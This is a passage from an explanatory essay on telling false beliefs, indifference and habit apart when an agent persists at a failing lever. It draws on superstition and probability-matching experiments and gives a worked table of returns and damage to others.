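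With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent with a slowly changing stored value stops after 16 failures on the original lever. An experimenter who assumes that the agent is rational, and knows that each press subtracts 0.02 from the total reward, would conclude that it expects a hazard of about 0.075. That hazard fits the behavior perfectly, but the agent has no belief about hazards. The mistake becomes visible on the reliable lever, where a rational agent expecting that hazard would stop after 4 failures and this one stops after 37. Inverse rational control therefore needs data from conditions not used in the fit.

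### Changing the belief

In a paper subtitled "Superstition or rational behavior?", Yu and Cohen use their Dynamic Belief Model to explain why people react to runs in random sequences. In the model, these reactions come from a belief that the world can change. If that is right, changing the belief should change the reactions, which a prior chosen afterwards to excuse them would give no reason to expect.

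Schüür, Tam and Maloney (2013) ran such an experiment in *Learning Patterns in Noise*. They objected that Yu and Cohen had made an ad hoc choice about which patterns people expect after a change. In their own task, 25 people pressed a left or right button depending on where a cartoon character appeared. The order was random, but people initially responded faster when the side changed than when it stayed the same.

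Everyone then trained on sequences in which the probability of a repetition changed on 18% of trials, each time with a warning. The new probabilities usually favoured repetitions for one group and alternations for the other. When the order became random again, the group trained on repetitions had lost its preference for alternations, while the other group had kept it. Schüür and colleagues call such behaviour "conditionally rational" because it follows rationally from one wrong assumption about the world.

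A rule that only forgets old trials can't explain how training affected responses so much later. The experiment shows that people learn which patterns to expect. It doesn't show that belief in change causes the reaction to runs, because both groups trained in a changing world. One group also got more practice at repeating responses, so habit might explain some of the difference.

Other evidence comes from choices between two options, one of which wins on 70% of trials and the other on 30%. People often choose the better option only about 70% of the time, which is called probability matching. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* explains that this wins on 58% of trials (0.7² + 0.3²). Always choosing the better option wins on 70%.

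Matching makes more sense to someone who thinks that each outcome depends on earlier ones. In 2010 Shawn Green, Charles Benson, Daniel Kersten and Paul Schrater found that a fully rational computer learner with mistaken beliefs of this kind behaved much as people do. When they changed the context so that people understood the outcomes to be independent, people's choices shifted drastically towards the best strategy, as Medical Xpress reported in *Study provides insights into the roots of gamblers' fallacies and other superstitions* (2010). This is better evidence that a mistaken belief explains matching than the similarity between the learner and people would be alone, because the researchers changed the belief and the choices changed with it.

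### Three verdicts on the same behaviour

Someone who reacts to runs in a random sequence can be reasoning well from a false belief, so the choice between superstition and rationality in Yu and Cohen's subtitle combines two separate questions, whether an agent reasons well from its prior and whether the prior fits the world. Even if the answer to both is yes, that doesn't settle whether other people should have to put up with the behaviour. For example, jumping early may be the best choice for a goalkeeper's feelings, but the team still concedes the goals.

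The worked model can show how far these verdicts diverge. Take a lever with a payoff rate of 0.1, a hazard of 0.01 and a cost of 0.02, and suppose that each press on the broken lever also does damage worth 0.1 to somebody else, perhaps by wearing out a shared motor. The table compares four agents, each of which stops at the best point given its own hazard estimate and what it cares about:

| Hazard the agent expects | Does it care about the damage? | Failures accepted | Its own return | Damage to others | Total |
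|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | No | 100 | 6.08 | 9.18 | −3.10 |
| 0.001 | Yes | 82 | 6.44 | 7.38 | −0.94 |
| 0.01 | No | 53 | 6.86 | 4.39 | 2.47 |
| 0.01 | Yes | 33 | 5.94 | 2.05 | 3.89 |

The agent in the top row persists rationally given its prior, but that prior underestimates the hazard by a factor of ten, and the agent does more damage than it gains from the pellets after the cost of pressing. Correcting the prior halves the damage, and the agent's gain then exceeds it. But someone else still has to pay for the motor, and the positive total doesn't justify that to them.

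If an agent's prior is too optimistic, the right remedy is to retrain it on levers that break more often. This retraining does not make an agent care about the damage, which requires changing its rewards. It also does not address the cause if the agent already knows that the lever is broken and presses out of habit. Breaking the habit requires changing whatever produces the press, for instance by removing the cue that triggers it, training a different response to the same cue or, in an agent like the one built by Moskovitz and colleagues, reducing the penalty for departing from the default policy. None of these changes would correct a wrong prior, so an agent that expects the lever to work would still have a reason to press it.

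Retraining a network on fragile levers can correct its prior, but it also gives the network practice at not pressing, which may weaken a habit. An improvement after retraining therefore doesn't prove that the prior was at fault. The people who bear the damage can disconnect the lever after 33 failures in a row without waiting for a diagnosis, which limits the harm whether the agent is mistaken, indifferent or acting from habit.
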